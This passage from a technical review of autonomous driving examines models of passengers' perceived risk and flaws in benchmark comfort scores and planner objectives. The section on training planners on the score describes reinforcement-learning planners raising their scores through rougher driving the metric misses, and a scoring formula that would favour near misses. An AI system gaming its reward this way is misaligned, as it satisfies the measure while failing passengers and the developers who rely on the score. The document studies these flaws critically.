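Step 4 does not affect the comparison, because the passenger's car has the same speed in both situations. Headway and the risk field do not capture the difference between the situations, though it would be obvious to anyone watching the road. The avoidance model gives the second situation about five times the risk of the first. The imagined velocities also explain why steady following can feel slightly risky even when nothing is about to happen.

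The example also shows a weakness in the version of the model that He and colleagues tested, which considers only one other vehicle and so assumes that the car is free to swerve. With traffic on both sides, the car would have to slow down by 8.3 m/s, and passengers would probably feel much less safe than the model predicts.

### How well the models fit ratings

He and colleagues compared four models on two sets of ratings, one from their 2022 experiment with merging and braking vehicles and one from the obstacle experiment by Kolekar and colleagues. The models were the avoidance model, the risk field, a regression based on the gap and the other vehicle's braking, and a collision-energy model that multiplies the energy of a possible crash by its probability.

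The table shows adjusted R², the share of variation in the average ratings that each model explains. The last two columns show results for models fitted to one experiment and tested on the other.

| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, fitted to obstacles | Obstacles, fitted to merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance difficulty | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Regression | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
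| Collision energy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Driver's risk field | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The avoidance model is the only one that works well in every column. The risk field does well only on the experiment that Kolekar and colleagues designed it for. Its fitted values also differ greatly between the two experiments, which would imply that drivers looked 8.1 s ahead in one and 1.2 s in the other. Without the imagined velocities, the avoidance model's R² for merging fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

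These figures are for averages over many people. For individual ratings, the avoidance model's typical error was about 2.3 points out of 10 in both experiments, even after the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to the same range. Participants had a steering wheel and could intervene, so neither experiment shows how well the models predict the ratings of passengers without controls.

The avoidance model is also slow. One calculation for the merging events took about 2.8 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor, so a planner comparing a thousand possible moments along different paths would need almost three seconds.

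*Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (2022) instead uses a four-parameter model with separate values for each driver, including how far ahead the driver predicts and how quickly risk fades with distance. On data from an obstacle-avoidance experiment, the model achieved an average R² of 0.88 for subjective signals, better than the published results for the risk field. But fitting a model to someone's past ratings is much easier than predicting how they will rate a new situation.

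In 2025, He and colleagues ran a harder test, using risk curves they had inferred from crowd ratings of motorway clips. They fitted the avoidance model and the risk field to some events and tested them on others. The average error was 1.62 points for the avoidance model and 2.12 for the risk field, compared with 0.51 for a neural network. The two formulas often predicted sudden spikes in risk or predicted that it would fall at the wrong time.

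This comparison favours the network because it can learn the preset bump shapes of the inferred curves, which the formulas cannot reproduce. Those shapes come from finger-pressure recordings. He, Happee and Wang chose not to use the timing of these recordings in their 2023 paper because participants seemed to press in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk at each moment. The network therefore predicts these curves best, but it may not be as good at predicting when passengers feel at risk.

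### What distance measures miss

Distance measures do not account for who might get hurt. The experiment by van Elburg and colleagues showed that a crossing pedestrian can make the same braking less comfortable. The collision-energy model would get this backwards. Its energy term is

energy = ½ × own mass × [other mass ÷ (own mass + other mass)]² × (relative speed)²

For a 1,500 kg car, hitting another car of the same mass gives a value about 110 times as high as hitting a 75 kg pedestrian at the same relative speed. The formula reflects harm to the people in the car, but passengers also worry about harming others.

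Every formula above also uses the vehicles' actual positions, regardless of what the passenger has seen. Zheng and colleagues told participants to look straight ahead, but a passenger reading a phone may not notice a short headway at all, or may be unpleasantly surprised by it when the car brakes.

Passengers who see a hazard may still doubt whether the driver or the automation has noticed it. In *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways*, researchers asked motorway passengers how sure they were that the driver had assessed each situation correctly. Passengers were most uncomfortable during lane changes, and approaching another vehicle was among the least uncomfortable situations, so measuring headway to the vehicle ahead would have missed much of their discomfort.

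*Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) cites evidence that gender, age and driving experience also influence perceived risk. The original regression from the 2022 experiment included gender and driving experience. It predicted ratings 0.47 points higher for women than for men, and 0.38 points lower for someone who had held a licence ten years longer. By comparison, halving the smallest gap added 1.7 points. When He and colleagues adapted the regression to calculate risk continuously, they dropped the personal terms.

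Trust built up over many rides is harder to include in a formula. Siebert and colleagues cite a road study in which frequent use of adaptive cruise control changed the distances drivers preferred. None of the formulas includes the number of previous rides, so a nervous first-time passenger and a daily commuter would get the same score. Beggiato and colleagues repeated their truck approaches after about two months, partly to see whether people got used to them, but six approaches are too few to show much about what happens after a hundred rides.

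### When felt and actual safety diverge

A passenger can feel unsafe when the actual risk is low. The car-following simulators kept both cars at the same speed, so a collision was impossible at any headway, yet participants still rated short headways as risky. On a real road, a headway of 0.18 s (4 m at 80 km/h) would be extremely dangerous with a human driver, who cannot react that quickly. An automated truck that receives a radio signal when the truck ahead brakes might react within 0.1 s. It would lose 2.2 m of the gap in that time, and the trucks would not touch if they braked equally hard. People's sense of a safe distance comes from driving with human reaction times. Their fear still has some basis, because the rear truck would hit the front one if its brakes were much weaker.

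The opposite error, feeling safe when there is a real risk, is more dangerous. Suppose a car drives smoothly at 50 km/h towards a parked van that hides a child about to step into the road. With no vehicle ahead, headway and time to collision are undefined, and the passenger sees no reason to worry. If the child steps out 15 m ahead, the car will reach the spot in about 1.1 s. A cautious planner would have slowed down before the van, but a passenger who had not thought of the danger might find that unnecessary.

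Felt safety can also fail to reflect the danger of higher speeds. In the 2014 experiment, participants on average rated a headway of 1.5 s as unpleasant at 50 km/h but harmless at 150 km/h, although a car has nine times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. Siebert and colleagues suggest that 50 km/h seemed too slow for the simulated country road. If so, the scenery affected the ratings more than the likely severity of a crash did.

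He, Happee and Wang propose that planners could use their model to choose paths that feel safer. The model would help a car keep a reassuring distance from vehicles that passengers can see, but it does not account for a child hidden behind a van. The planner would need a separate estimate of actual collision risk that includes road users neither the passenger nor the car's sensors can see yet.

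## Comfort scores in driving benchmarks

Most planner developers test their software without passengers. They use a driving benchmark, a fixed collection of traffic situations with rules for scoring what the planner does in each. Several widely used benchmarks include a comfort score, which a program computes from the car's motion alone. The program only checks whether the motion stays within certain bounds, so despite its name, the score does not measure how the ride would feel.

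nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive all score comfort with versions of one rule, which the nuPlan team wrote and the other two teams adapted. In 2026, three papers reported serious problems with these scores.

### A pass mark taken from human drivers

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how they built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. People drove the cars by hand, with instructions to drive naturally and safely. The benchmark's simulator starts from a moment in these recordings and lets a planner take over. A program then checks six quantities throughout the drive. If any of them goes out of bounds even once, the comfort score for the whole scenario is zero:

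comfort = 1 if all six quantities stay within their bounds at every moment, otherwise 0

In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues compare the planner's motion with bounds based on the human driving they observed. NAVSIM uses the same bounds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues say in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they took them from nuPlan and that the bounds reflect "the human driver". The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, which documents a version of NAVSIM's scoring rules adapted to Autoware's driving software, lists the values.

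| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Forward or backward jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk, all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s (54° per second) |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² (111° per second squared) |

The table has seven rows because forward acceleration and braking are two ends of one quantity.

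A pass-or-fail rule discards most of the information in these measurements. A car that takes every bend at 4.8 m/s² gets full marks, while one that drives gently except for a moment at 4.9 m/s² gets none. A slight excess also gets the same score as a violent one.

Bounds based on human driving show whether a planner drove more roughly than people sometimes do, but not whether a passenger would have liked the ride. The people recorded were driving, so they chose the forces they felt and knew when to expect them. Even a considerate driver occasionally brakes hard, and a bound loose enough to allow this also lets a planner brake that hard at every junction.

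nuPlan's own labels suggest how loose the sideways bound is. To find interesting situations in the recordings, the team defined a category called "high lateral acceleration", which covers 1.5 to 3 m/s². A planner could exceed the top of that range by 60% and still pass the comfort test.

### The bounds and passengers' own thresholds

Passengers in a simulator objected to motion much weaker than the benchmark's bounds. The next table compares two of the thresholds from the pulse experiment by de Winkel and colleagues with those bounds.

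| Direction | Top of "so-so" | "Terrible" above | Benchmark bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.23 m/s² | 2.12 m/s² | 2.40 m/s² |
| Backward (braking) | 1.13 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways | 0.98 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² | 4.89 m/s² |

All three bounds are above the level at which the pulses became "terrible". The gap is largest for sideways motion, where the bound is five times the top of the "so-so" band. A car could take a bend with a 40 m radius at 50 km/h and still pass the comfort test, but it would have to slow to about 22 km/h to stay below 0.98 m/s².

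The bound may be less than five times too high, because the participants had their eyes closed and could not anticipate the pulses, many of which lasted less than a second. A passenger who sees a bend coming can lean into it, and the force builds up more gradually. Simulators may also make forces seem too strong, as Bellem's lane-change experiment suggested. But even if the true threshold were twice as high, the bound would still be about two and a half times that threshold.

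The passenger threshold marks the limit of what people found acceptable, while the benchmark's bound has to allow nearly everything that ordinary drivers do. A vehicle that fails the test is probably driving roughly, but one that passes may still be uncomfortable.

The jerk bounds are harder to compare with passengers' ratings, because participants in the same experiment disagreed about whether higher jerk was worse. nuPlan's method of calculating jerk is another problem. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), nuPlan smooths the acceleration over 0.8 s, fits a curve to 15 readings covering 1.5 s, and takes the slope in the middle as the jerk.

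This can hide a very abrupt change. Suppose a car travelling at a steady speed starts braking at 4 m/s² within a tenth of a second. The actual jerk is 40 m/s³, but the fitted curve spreads the change over the whole window, so its steepest slope is only about 4.0 m/s³, just within the bound of 4.13 m/s³. The calculated jerk for a sudden step has about the same numerical value as the step itself, so a car that goes from no braking to any permitted level of braking will pass, however abruptly it does so. The lurch at the end of a stop, when the deceleration suddenly drops to zero, passes for the same reason. A sudden switch from strong acceleration to strong braking would still fail, because that step is larger.

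### NAVSIM and the disappearing differences

NAVSIM applies the bounds to much shorter drives. The planner receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of a car along this plan, and the program checks the resulting motion against the bounds. The other vehicles repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the planner does.

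Dauner and colleagues also tested a baseline that drives straight ahead at a constant speed. In a set of challenging situations, it left the drivable area about 41% of the time and scored 22.4 out of 100 overall. Its comfort score was 100, slightly higher than the human drivers' 99.9. This score is correct under the rule, because a car that never brakes or turns cannot exceed any of the bounds. Since a perfect comfort score requires no skill, comfort is meaningful only alongside the other scores.

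Recent planners have nearly perfect comfort scores too. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 planners on the first version of NAVSIM. The planners' total scores range from 81.7 to 93.6, but their comfort scores barely distinguish them. Seventeen score 99.9 or 100 for comfort, and the other two score 99.3 and 96.7.

Planners' comfort scores can differ more on longer drives, because the car has more chances to exceed the comfort limits. In the first nuPlan competition, the winning planner failed the comfort test in about 8% of scenarios, while the runner-up failed in about 1%.

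### History comfort and extended comfort

The second version of NAVSIM replaces the comfort score with two others, one of which is history comfort. The original test started at the first moment of the plan, so it could miss a sudden change from the car's existing motion, such as a plan that began with a right turn when the car was already turning left. According to the Autoware Foundation, history comfort joins 1.5 s of recorded motion to the four-second plan and applies the same six bounds to the whole sequence. A planner that fails is excused if the human driver failed in the same situation.

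Extended comfort works differently. It compares two successive plans over the period that both of them cover. For each moment in this overlap, the program subtracts the motion in the old plan from the motion in the new one. It then calculates the root mean square of the differences:

difference = √[mean of (value in new plan − value in old plan)²]

The planner passes if the difference between its successive plans is at most 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration. The test makes no exception based on the human driver's result, because the human driver has no successive plans to compare.

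Extended comfort therefore measures how closely successive plans agree. If a planner produces a plan to brake at 1 m/s² for the next few seconds, and half a second later produces one to brake at 2 m/s², it fails because the plans differ by 1 m/s². A planner that produces plans to brake at 4 m/s² both times passes, although its passengers would feel a much stronger force.

Most of the motion that the program compares never takes place. If the car makes a new plan every half second, it drives only the first eighth of each four-second plan before replacing it. The plan for three seconds ahead could therefore keep changing without the passenger noticing. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their own graphs of successive plans show consistency between predictions, not the measured motion of a car.

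Consistent plans are still desirable, because a car that repeatedly revises its plan for the next half second may sway or surge, which passengers might find unnatural. But changing a plan is sometimes right, for instance when a pedestrian steps into the road. The extended comfort metric counts a large enough change as a failure, whether or not the passenger can see the reason for it.

Of the two new scores, extended comfort separates planners far more clearly. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it ranges from 53.9 to 87.9, while history comfort ranges only from 97.3 to 98.3. However, nobody has shown that passengers would rank the planners in the order of their extended comfort scores.

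### When developers train planners on the score

Developers increasingly use benchmark scores to train planners as well as to compare them. The planner first learns to imitate human driving, then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it tries many actions and learns to prefer those with higher scores. Gaps in a comfort score matter more when it is used for training, because the planner can learn to raise its score by driving in uncomfortable ways that the score does not measure.

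In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined how a planner's motion changes when its score improves. They tested published planners, most of them in versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and measured motion that the benchmark's total score might miss. On NAVSIM, only 0.14% of evaluations failed the comfort test. In a closer analysis of two versions of one planner and the human drivers, even the quantity nearest its limit averaged only about a third of the permitted value.

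Motion at a third of a bound may still be uncomfortable. For sideways acceleration, a third would be 1.6 m/s², well above the 0.98 m/s² at which the "so-so" band ended for de Winkel's participants. A planner could become noticeably rougher or smoother in this range without changing its comfort score.

Zhu and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by comparing versions of a planner called Plan-R1 from before and after reinforcement learning. They ran the comparison on nuPlan, once with traffic that replayed the recordings and once with traffic that reacted to the car.

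| Change after reinforcement learning | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Total score (0 to 1) | +0.034 | +0.067 |
| Peak forward or backward jerk | +0.14 m/s³ | +0.21 m/s³ |
| Peak total jerk | +0.07 m/s³ | +0.15 m/s³ |
| Comfort score (0 to 1) | −0.002 | −0.009 |

The total score improved while the jerk peaks rose, but the comfort score hardly changed. In replayed traffic, its change was not statistically significant. The comfort score can therefore miss a real change in motion. However, the increase in jerk was at most 5% of the bound, and passengers might not notice it.

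NAVSIM's simulated controller hides larger changes because it follows the plan only approximately and smooths out sharp movements before the program checks them. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans of one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². In the motion the controller produced from those plans, peak forward or backward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The two measures are not exactly comparable, but the plans clearly became much rougher than the motion that counted towards the score.

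Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the plans of another planner, DiffusionDrive v2. This removed 70 to 74% of the jitter in the planned direction of travel but changed the average total score by less than 0.01. In one situation, a visibly wavering plan scored 0.98, while the human driver scored 0.88. Both passed the comfort test. Whether a passenger would have felt the wavering depends on how closely the controller in a real car follows the plan.

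Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort rule with three continuous versions, and DiffusionDrive v2 kept its lead over its predecessor under all three. A finer scale could show differences in the executed motion, but not those the controller had already smoothed out.

The same kind of training had a large effect on extended comfort. In scenes from the original recordings, reinforcement learning reduced the pass rate from 76–81% to 20–34% for three of four planners. The fourth planner, NoRD, improved from 60% to 65%. Training on a score therefore does not always make successive plans less consistent, although it did for three of these planners.

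### Bench2Drive and the car that stands still

Bench2Drive tests planners on 220 routes in CARLA, a simulator that renders what the car's cameras would see and lets other traffic respond to the car. Each route contains a difficult event, such as an obstacle or a vehicle that brakes suddenly. Almost every car would break a bound at some point on such a route and so score zero under nuPlan's rule. Bench2Drive therefore divides each route into one-second segments, and its comfort score is the percentage of segments in which the car stays within all the bounds.

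*Comfortably Stuck* identifies several errors in the program that calculates this score:

- It assumes ten readings a second, but CARLA records twenty, so it doubles every jerk value.
- It smooths the data over 0.35 s, much less than nuPlan does, which leaves more noise in the jerk.
- It compares yaw rates in degrees with bounds in radians, which makes them 57 times too large.
- It uses the yaw rate in place of the yaw acceleration.
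- It smooths each second separately, which distorts the values at the beginning and end.

The degrees error alone makes normal driving fail. The yaw rate bound of 0.95 radians per second becomes 0.95 degrees per second, so a car would need more than a minute and a half to turn a right-angled corner.

As a result, the program rated almost every second of driving as uncomfortable. But a stationary car always passes, because it has no acceleration, jerk or yaw rate. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight driving models on all the routes and recorded how long each one stood still. The "driving score" in their results is Bench2Drive's main measure, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

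| Model | Time standing still | Original comfort score | Score after fixing the errors | Score by distance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
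| TFv6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

The original comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still, and for several models the two numbers were almost equal. VAD and UniAD drove the worst and often got stuck, yet they had the highest comfort scores.

Correcting the program reduced the correlation to 0.66 but did not remove the underlying problem. Suppose, for example, that three cars attempt a 150 m route in a simulation with a 60 s time limit. The first drives at 5 m/s and finishes in 30 s, but is outside the bounds for 6 s. The second gives a rough ride for 3 s, covers 15 m and then stalls. The third never sets off.

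| | Finishes the route | Stalls after 15 m | Never sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds in the simulation | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Seconds outside the bounds | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Comfort score by time | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Comfort score by distance | 80% | 0% | One segment at most |

Even with a faultless program, the stalled car scores higher for comfort than the car that completes its route, and the parked car scores 100%. The longer the stalled car stands still, the closer its score gets to 100%. A passenger would probably not call that trip comfortable, particularly if the car had stopped in the middle of a junction.

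The last row uses the solution that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose. They divide each route into 100 segments of equal length, typically one to two metres, and count a segment as comfortable if the car stays within the bounds while crossing it. They then pool the segments from all routes. A stationary car enters no new segments, so waiting cannot improve its score. The stalled car in the example gets no credit for its 57 seconds of waiting, and the parked car adds at most one segment to its model's total.

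### Twenty methods on a downward slope

Many of the same researchers examined the score because they were developing a method for controlling a car's speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the comfort and driving scores of twenty methods on Bench2Drive. Methods with higher driving scores tended to have lower comfort scores, with a correlation of −0.73. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had a driving score of only 30.5, while the methods with the best driving scores had comfort scores of around 20.

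The researchers attribute this pattern to cars that stall or creep, and reject the literal reading that a car has to drive uncomfortably to drive well. They left the comfort score out of their main comparison, although their own two versions ranked second and fourth for comfort among the seven methods with driving scores above 70.

They also object to using bounds from ordinary driving on routes that Bench2Drive's designers deliberately made difficult. When a vehicle ahead brakes without warning, a planner may well be right to brake harder than the bound allows, but it then loses comfort points for avoiding the crash. This objection is weaker than the one about standing still, because emergency braking really is uncomfortable and recording it as comfortable would be misleading. Treating it as evidence of a poor driving style would be equally misleading.

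The correlation across twenty methods does not show that standing still caused the pattern, because the comparison does not include how long each car was stationary. The evidence for that cause comes from the eight models in *Comfortably Stuck*. The two papers share most of their authors and some of their models, so neither independently confirms the other. But the coding errors and the effect of counting seconds do not depend on which models were chosen, and anyone can check them.

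### What the distance-based score still lacks

Basing segments on distance reduced the correlation between comfort and standing still to 0.06. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues designed the correction to remove that link, so they point out that the drop confirms only that it works as intended, not that the new score measures comfort.

As an outside check, they compared the new score with each model's speed relative to the surrounding traffic, on the assumption that faster driving should be less comfortable. The correlation was −0.69, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The original score showed no clear relationship with speed. The apparent conflict between comfort and driving score disappeared when they allowed for differences in speed, but with only eight models, they could not rule out a weaker conflict.

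The assumption behind this check is plausible, but a score can agree with it and still be wrong about how comfortable passengers are. A formula that measured only slowness would pass the check perfectly. The check also doesn't test differences between models that drive at similar speeds, where developers would most want to use the score. For example, SparseDriveV2 and TFv6 kept almost the same pace relative to traffic, yet their new comfort scores differ by 21 points, and only passengers could say whether that difference is noticeable.

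Counting by distance also gives too little weight to slow driving, because passengers experience a ride in time. If a car in a queue lurches forward for a minute and advances 10 m, those metres count as much as 10 m at 50 km/h, which take 0.7 s. The jolt at the end of a stop would spoil only a segment or two. Stop-and-go driving therefore has little influence on the score, although it is one of the surest ways to make people carsick.

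A model that gets stuck before the difficult event on a route may still benefit, because only the easier metres leading up to the event count towards its score. This might partly explain why UniAD, which completed just 11% of routes successfully, has the second-highest score by distance. UniAD could also drive more gently than the other models. Comparing the models only on segments that all of them reached would help to separate these explanations.

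The number of segments also affects the score. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues divided routes into 10, 20, 50 and 100 segments, the order of the models they tested stayed the same, but the scores changed considerably. A score of 70 therefore has no fixed meaning, and people would have to agree on the length of a segment before setting a minimum for acceptable comfort.

Most importantly, the new score keeps nuPlan's bounds. It corrects how the program applies them, but the bounds still come from the behaviour of human drivers, and no passenger rated any of the rides. The researchers could test the score without driving the routes again, because they recorded the cars' motion throughout. A moving simulator could reproduce selected stretches for volunteers, who would rate their comfort without knowing which model was driving. If the ratings did not track the score, researchers could use them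 to set new bounds that reflect passengers' comfort.

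## Weighing comfort against safety and progress

A planner often has no path that is best for safety, progress and comfort at once. Slowing early for a pedestrian who might step out makes the trip longer, and swerving around a fallen branch throws the passenger sideways. Even with a perfect measure of comfort, developers would have to decide how much comfort to give up for a quicker trip or a lower crash risk. They can combine the aims in a weighted sum, forbid motion beyond certain limits, rank the aims in a strict order, or learn the weights from people.

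### Weighted sums

The simplest method gives each aim a score and a weight, and adds them up:

total = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort

The planner then chooses the path with the highest total, so the weights act as exchange rates. Dauner and colleagues publish theirs for the first version of NAVSIM, which makes the exchange rates easy to work out:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

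Every term lies between 0 and 1, and the result is usually multiplied by 100. Time to collision scores 1 if it stays above 0.9 s and 0 otherwise. Comfort is also scored 1 or 0. Progress is the distance the car covered divided by the distance the program estimates it could have covered safely.

Failing the comfort test lowers the score by 2 ÷ 12, or 16.7 points out of 100. Losing 40 points of progress lowers it by the same amount, because progress has a weight of 5 and 5 × 0.4 is also 2. A plan that covers 60% of the possible distance comfortably therefore scores 83.3, the same as one that covers all of it but breaks a comfort bound. Each plan lasts only four seconds, so at a steady speed the slower car ends up about 1.6 s behind. The formula comes from PDM-Closed, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, so there is no particular reason to expect passengers to weigh comfort against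 progress in the same way.

A weighted sum also lets comfort and progress make up for danger. For example, a smooth plan that makes full progress but comes within 0.9 s of a collision scores (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 58 points. A plan that avoids the near miss by braking hard, which fails the comfort test and cuts progress to 30%, scores (5 + 1.5 + 0) ÷ 12, or 54 points. Training a planner on this formula would therefore favor the near miss.

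The comfort weight in this version hardly affects the ranking of planners. As the previous section showed, nearly all of them pass the comfort test nearly all the time, so they get the same 16.7 points. Doubling the weight would change little, because their comfort scores barely differ.

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that many passengers might choose, whatever the weights. Suppose a brisk path scores 100 for progress and 0 for comfort, a gentle path scores 0 for progress and 100 for comfort, and a compromise scores 45 for both. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 45, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 50, so the planner will never choose the compromise.

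### A larger share for comfort in NAVSIM's second version

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM. It has two comfort tests, history comfort and extended comfort, and a new test of lane keeping. These three tests each have a weight of 2, while progress and time to collision keep their weights of 5. Penalties for driving on the wrong side of the road and running a red light now multiply the score, as the penalty for collisions already did.

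According to *Latent-WAM++* (2026), when the evaluator cannot calculate extended comfort, it drops this term and rescales the remaining weights, which gives the last column of the table.

| | First version | Second version | Second version without extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all weights | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Weight of comfort | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Comfort's share | 17% | 25% | 14% |
| Progress's share | 42% | 31% | 36% |
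| Cost of failing one comfort test | 16.7 points | 12.5 points | 14.3 points |

Comfort's share of the score rises by half, but failing either test lowers the score less than before. Failing one still lowers it as much as losing 40 points of progress, and failing both lowers it as much as losing 80.

The full benchmark also has a second stage, which tests the planner from positions near the end of its first plan. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. A planner that fails one comfort test in both stages and is otherwise perfect gets 0.875 × 0.875, or 76.6 points, so it loses 23.4 points instead of 12.5.

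The smoothest planners still do not score highest, even with this larger penalty. In March 2026, PDM-Closed had the highest total of the eleven planners that Cao and colleagues compared, at 56.6. It passed extended comfort only 36% of the time in the first stage and 30% in the second. The baseline that drives straight ahead at constant speed passed about 60% of the time in both stages, but its total was 11.4. Cao and colleagues see a trade-off in PDM-Closed's results that earlier benchmarks had not shown. However, extended comfort compares successive plans, so the trade-off may have more to do with how consistent those plans are than with how the ride feels.

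The two comfort tests have the same weight, but extended comfort again separates planners far more. In the first stage, its pass rates ranged from 28% to 79%, a difference worth up to about 6 points before the multiplied terms were applied, compared with about 1 point for history comfort.

### Hard limits on motion

A developer who does not want to trade away any comfort can set limits on motion that the car must not exceed. *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020), a common starting point, defines an envelope of acceptable motion by limiting forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, forward or backward jerk, and sideways jerk. The limits can differ between users, and in the profiles for cars, the braking limit is looser than the forward acceleration limit.

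*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence behind three versions of this envelope. The tightest is based on when standing passengers on public transport lose their balance. The "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated people, and the "aggressive" one uses the extremes of observed human driving. Losing one's balance differs from feeling discomfort, and the aggressive profile has the same weakness as nuPlan's bounds, which also come from drivers.

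Bae and colleagues use the limits as soft constraints, which a planner can exceed but is penalized for exceeding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead remove uncomfortable actions from the planner's choices. Their planner picks one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering every tenth of a second. In an ordinary simulator these combinations are fixed, and the planner can go from full braking to full throttle in one step.

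Cutting off excessive commands at the limit works poorly at high speed. Sideways acceleration in a given bend grows with the square of speed, so a steering angle that is harmless at 10 m/s produces four times the sideways acceleration at 20 m/s. Most of the 91 options then end up at the limit, and the planner can no longer steer precisely. The new method calculates which actions keep the car inside the envelope at that moment and spreads all 91 options across them.

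The researchers tested the method on 10,000 short scenes from recorded traffic, with the trained planner driving every vehicle in the scene.

| Limits on motion | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive envelope | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal envelope | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that enforcing the envelope reduces performance only slightly, because the share of vehicles reaching their goals fell by only about two percentage points under the aggressive profile. That seems to understate the effect, since collisions more than tripled. However, the unrestricted planner avoided some crashes by using abrupt manoeuvres that, according to the researchers, almost no human driver would choose and no passenger would accept. A fairer comparison is between the two envelopes, where tightening the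 limits from aggressive to normal raised collisions by 38%. The researchers acknowledge that the tighter limits leave less room for defensive reactions.

The limits also did not reward gentler driving within them. Under the aggressive envelope, forward or backward acceleration exceeded the normal limits for about 74% of driving time. This broke no rules, but a passenger would probably have hated the ride. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest combining hard limits with rewards for a better driving style within them.

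### When only hard braking avoids a crash

The danger of a hard limit is clearest in an emergency. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the car starts braking immediately. On a dry road it could brake at 8 m/s².

| Limit on the car's braking | Result |
|---|---|
| None, with full braking at once | Stops after 14 m |
| Deceleration of at most 4 m/s² | Hits the child at 29 km/h |
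| Deceleration of at most 2 m/s² | Hits the child at 43 km/h |
| Jerk of at most 4 m/s³, but full braking allowed | Hits the child at 38 km/h |

The danger of the jerk limit is especially easy to miss, because the limit still permits full braking. But the brakes would need 2 s to reach full strength, and the car reaches the child in about 1.5 s.

A penalty for harsh motion would not have this problem if the penalty for a collision were large enough. Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that a planner will then accept an uncomfortable manoeuvre whenever the benefit outweighs the discomfort. This objection is fair in ordinary traffic, but in an emergency the planner should accept such a manoeuvre. They also point out that developers can choose looser limits. Looser limits help the child, but they also permit harsher driving for the rest of the trip, unless the car loosens them only in emergencies.

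### Strict priority

Another way to protect safety is to rank the aims. The planner first finds the safest paths, uses progress only to choose among them, and uses comfort only to break any remaining ties. It therefore never accepts more risk for a more comfortable ride.

Taken literally, this rule makes comfort almost irrelevant, because two paths rarely have exactly the same estimated risk. If braking hard had a crash risk of 1.00 in a million and slowing gently had a risk of 1.01 in a million, the car would brake hard, even though the difference is far smaller than the error in the estimates. The car might also never set off, since staying parked is often safest.

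Developers can treat all paths above some safety threshold as equally safe instead of weighting safety against comfort. The threshold then determines how much safety the planner can give up for comfort. With a time-to-collision threshold of 0.9 s, a path with 0.91 s counts as just as safe as one with 5 s, so the planner may choose the 0.91 s path for a tiny gain in comfort.

NAVSIM combines ranking and weighting. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in any of the multiplied terms makes the whole score zero, while the added terms allow compromises, for example between comfort and progress. Avoiding a crash with another vehicle therefore takes priority over comfort, but keeping a safe time to collision does not. This kind of veto also can't rank the available paths when all of them fail. If a collision is unavoidable, a bump at 5 km/h and a crash at 50 km/h both score zero.

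### Weights learned from people

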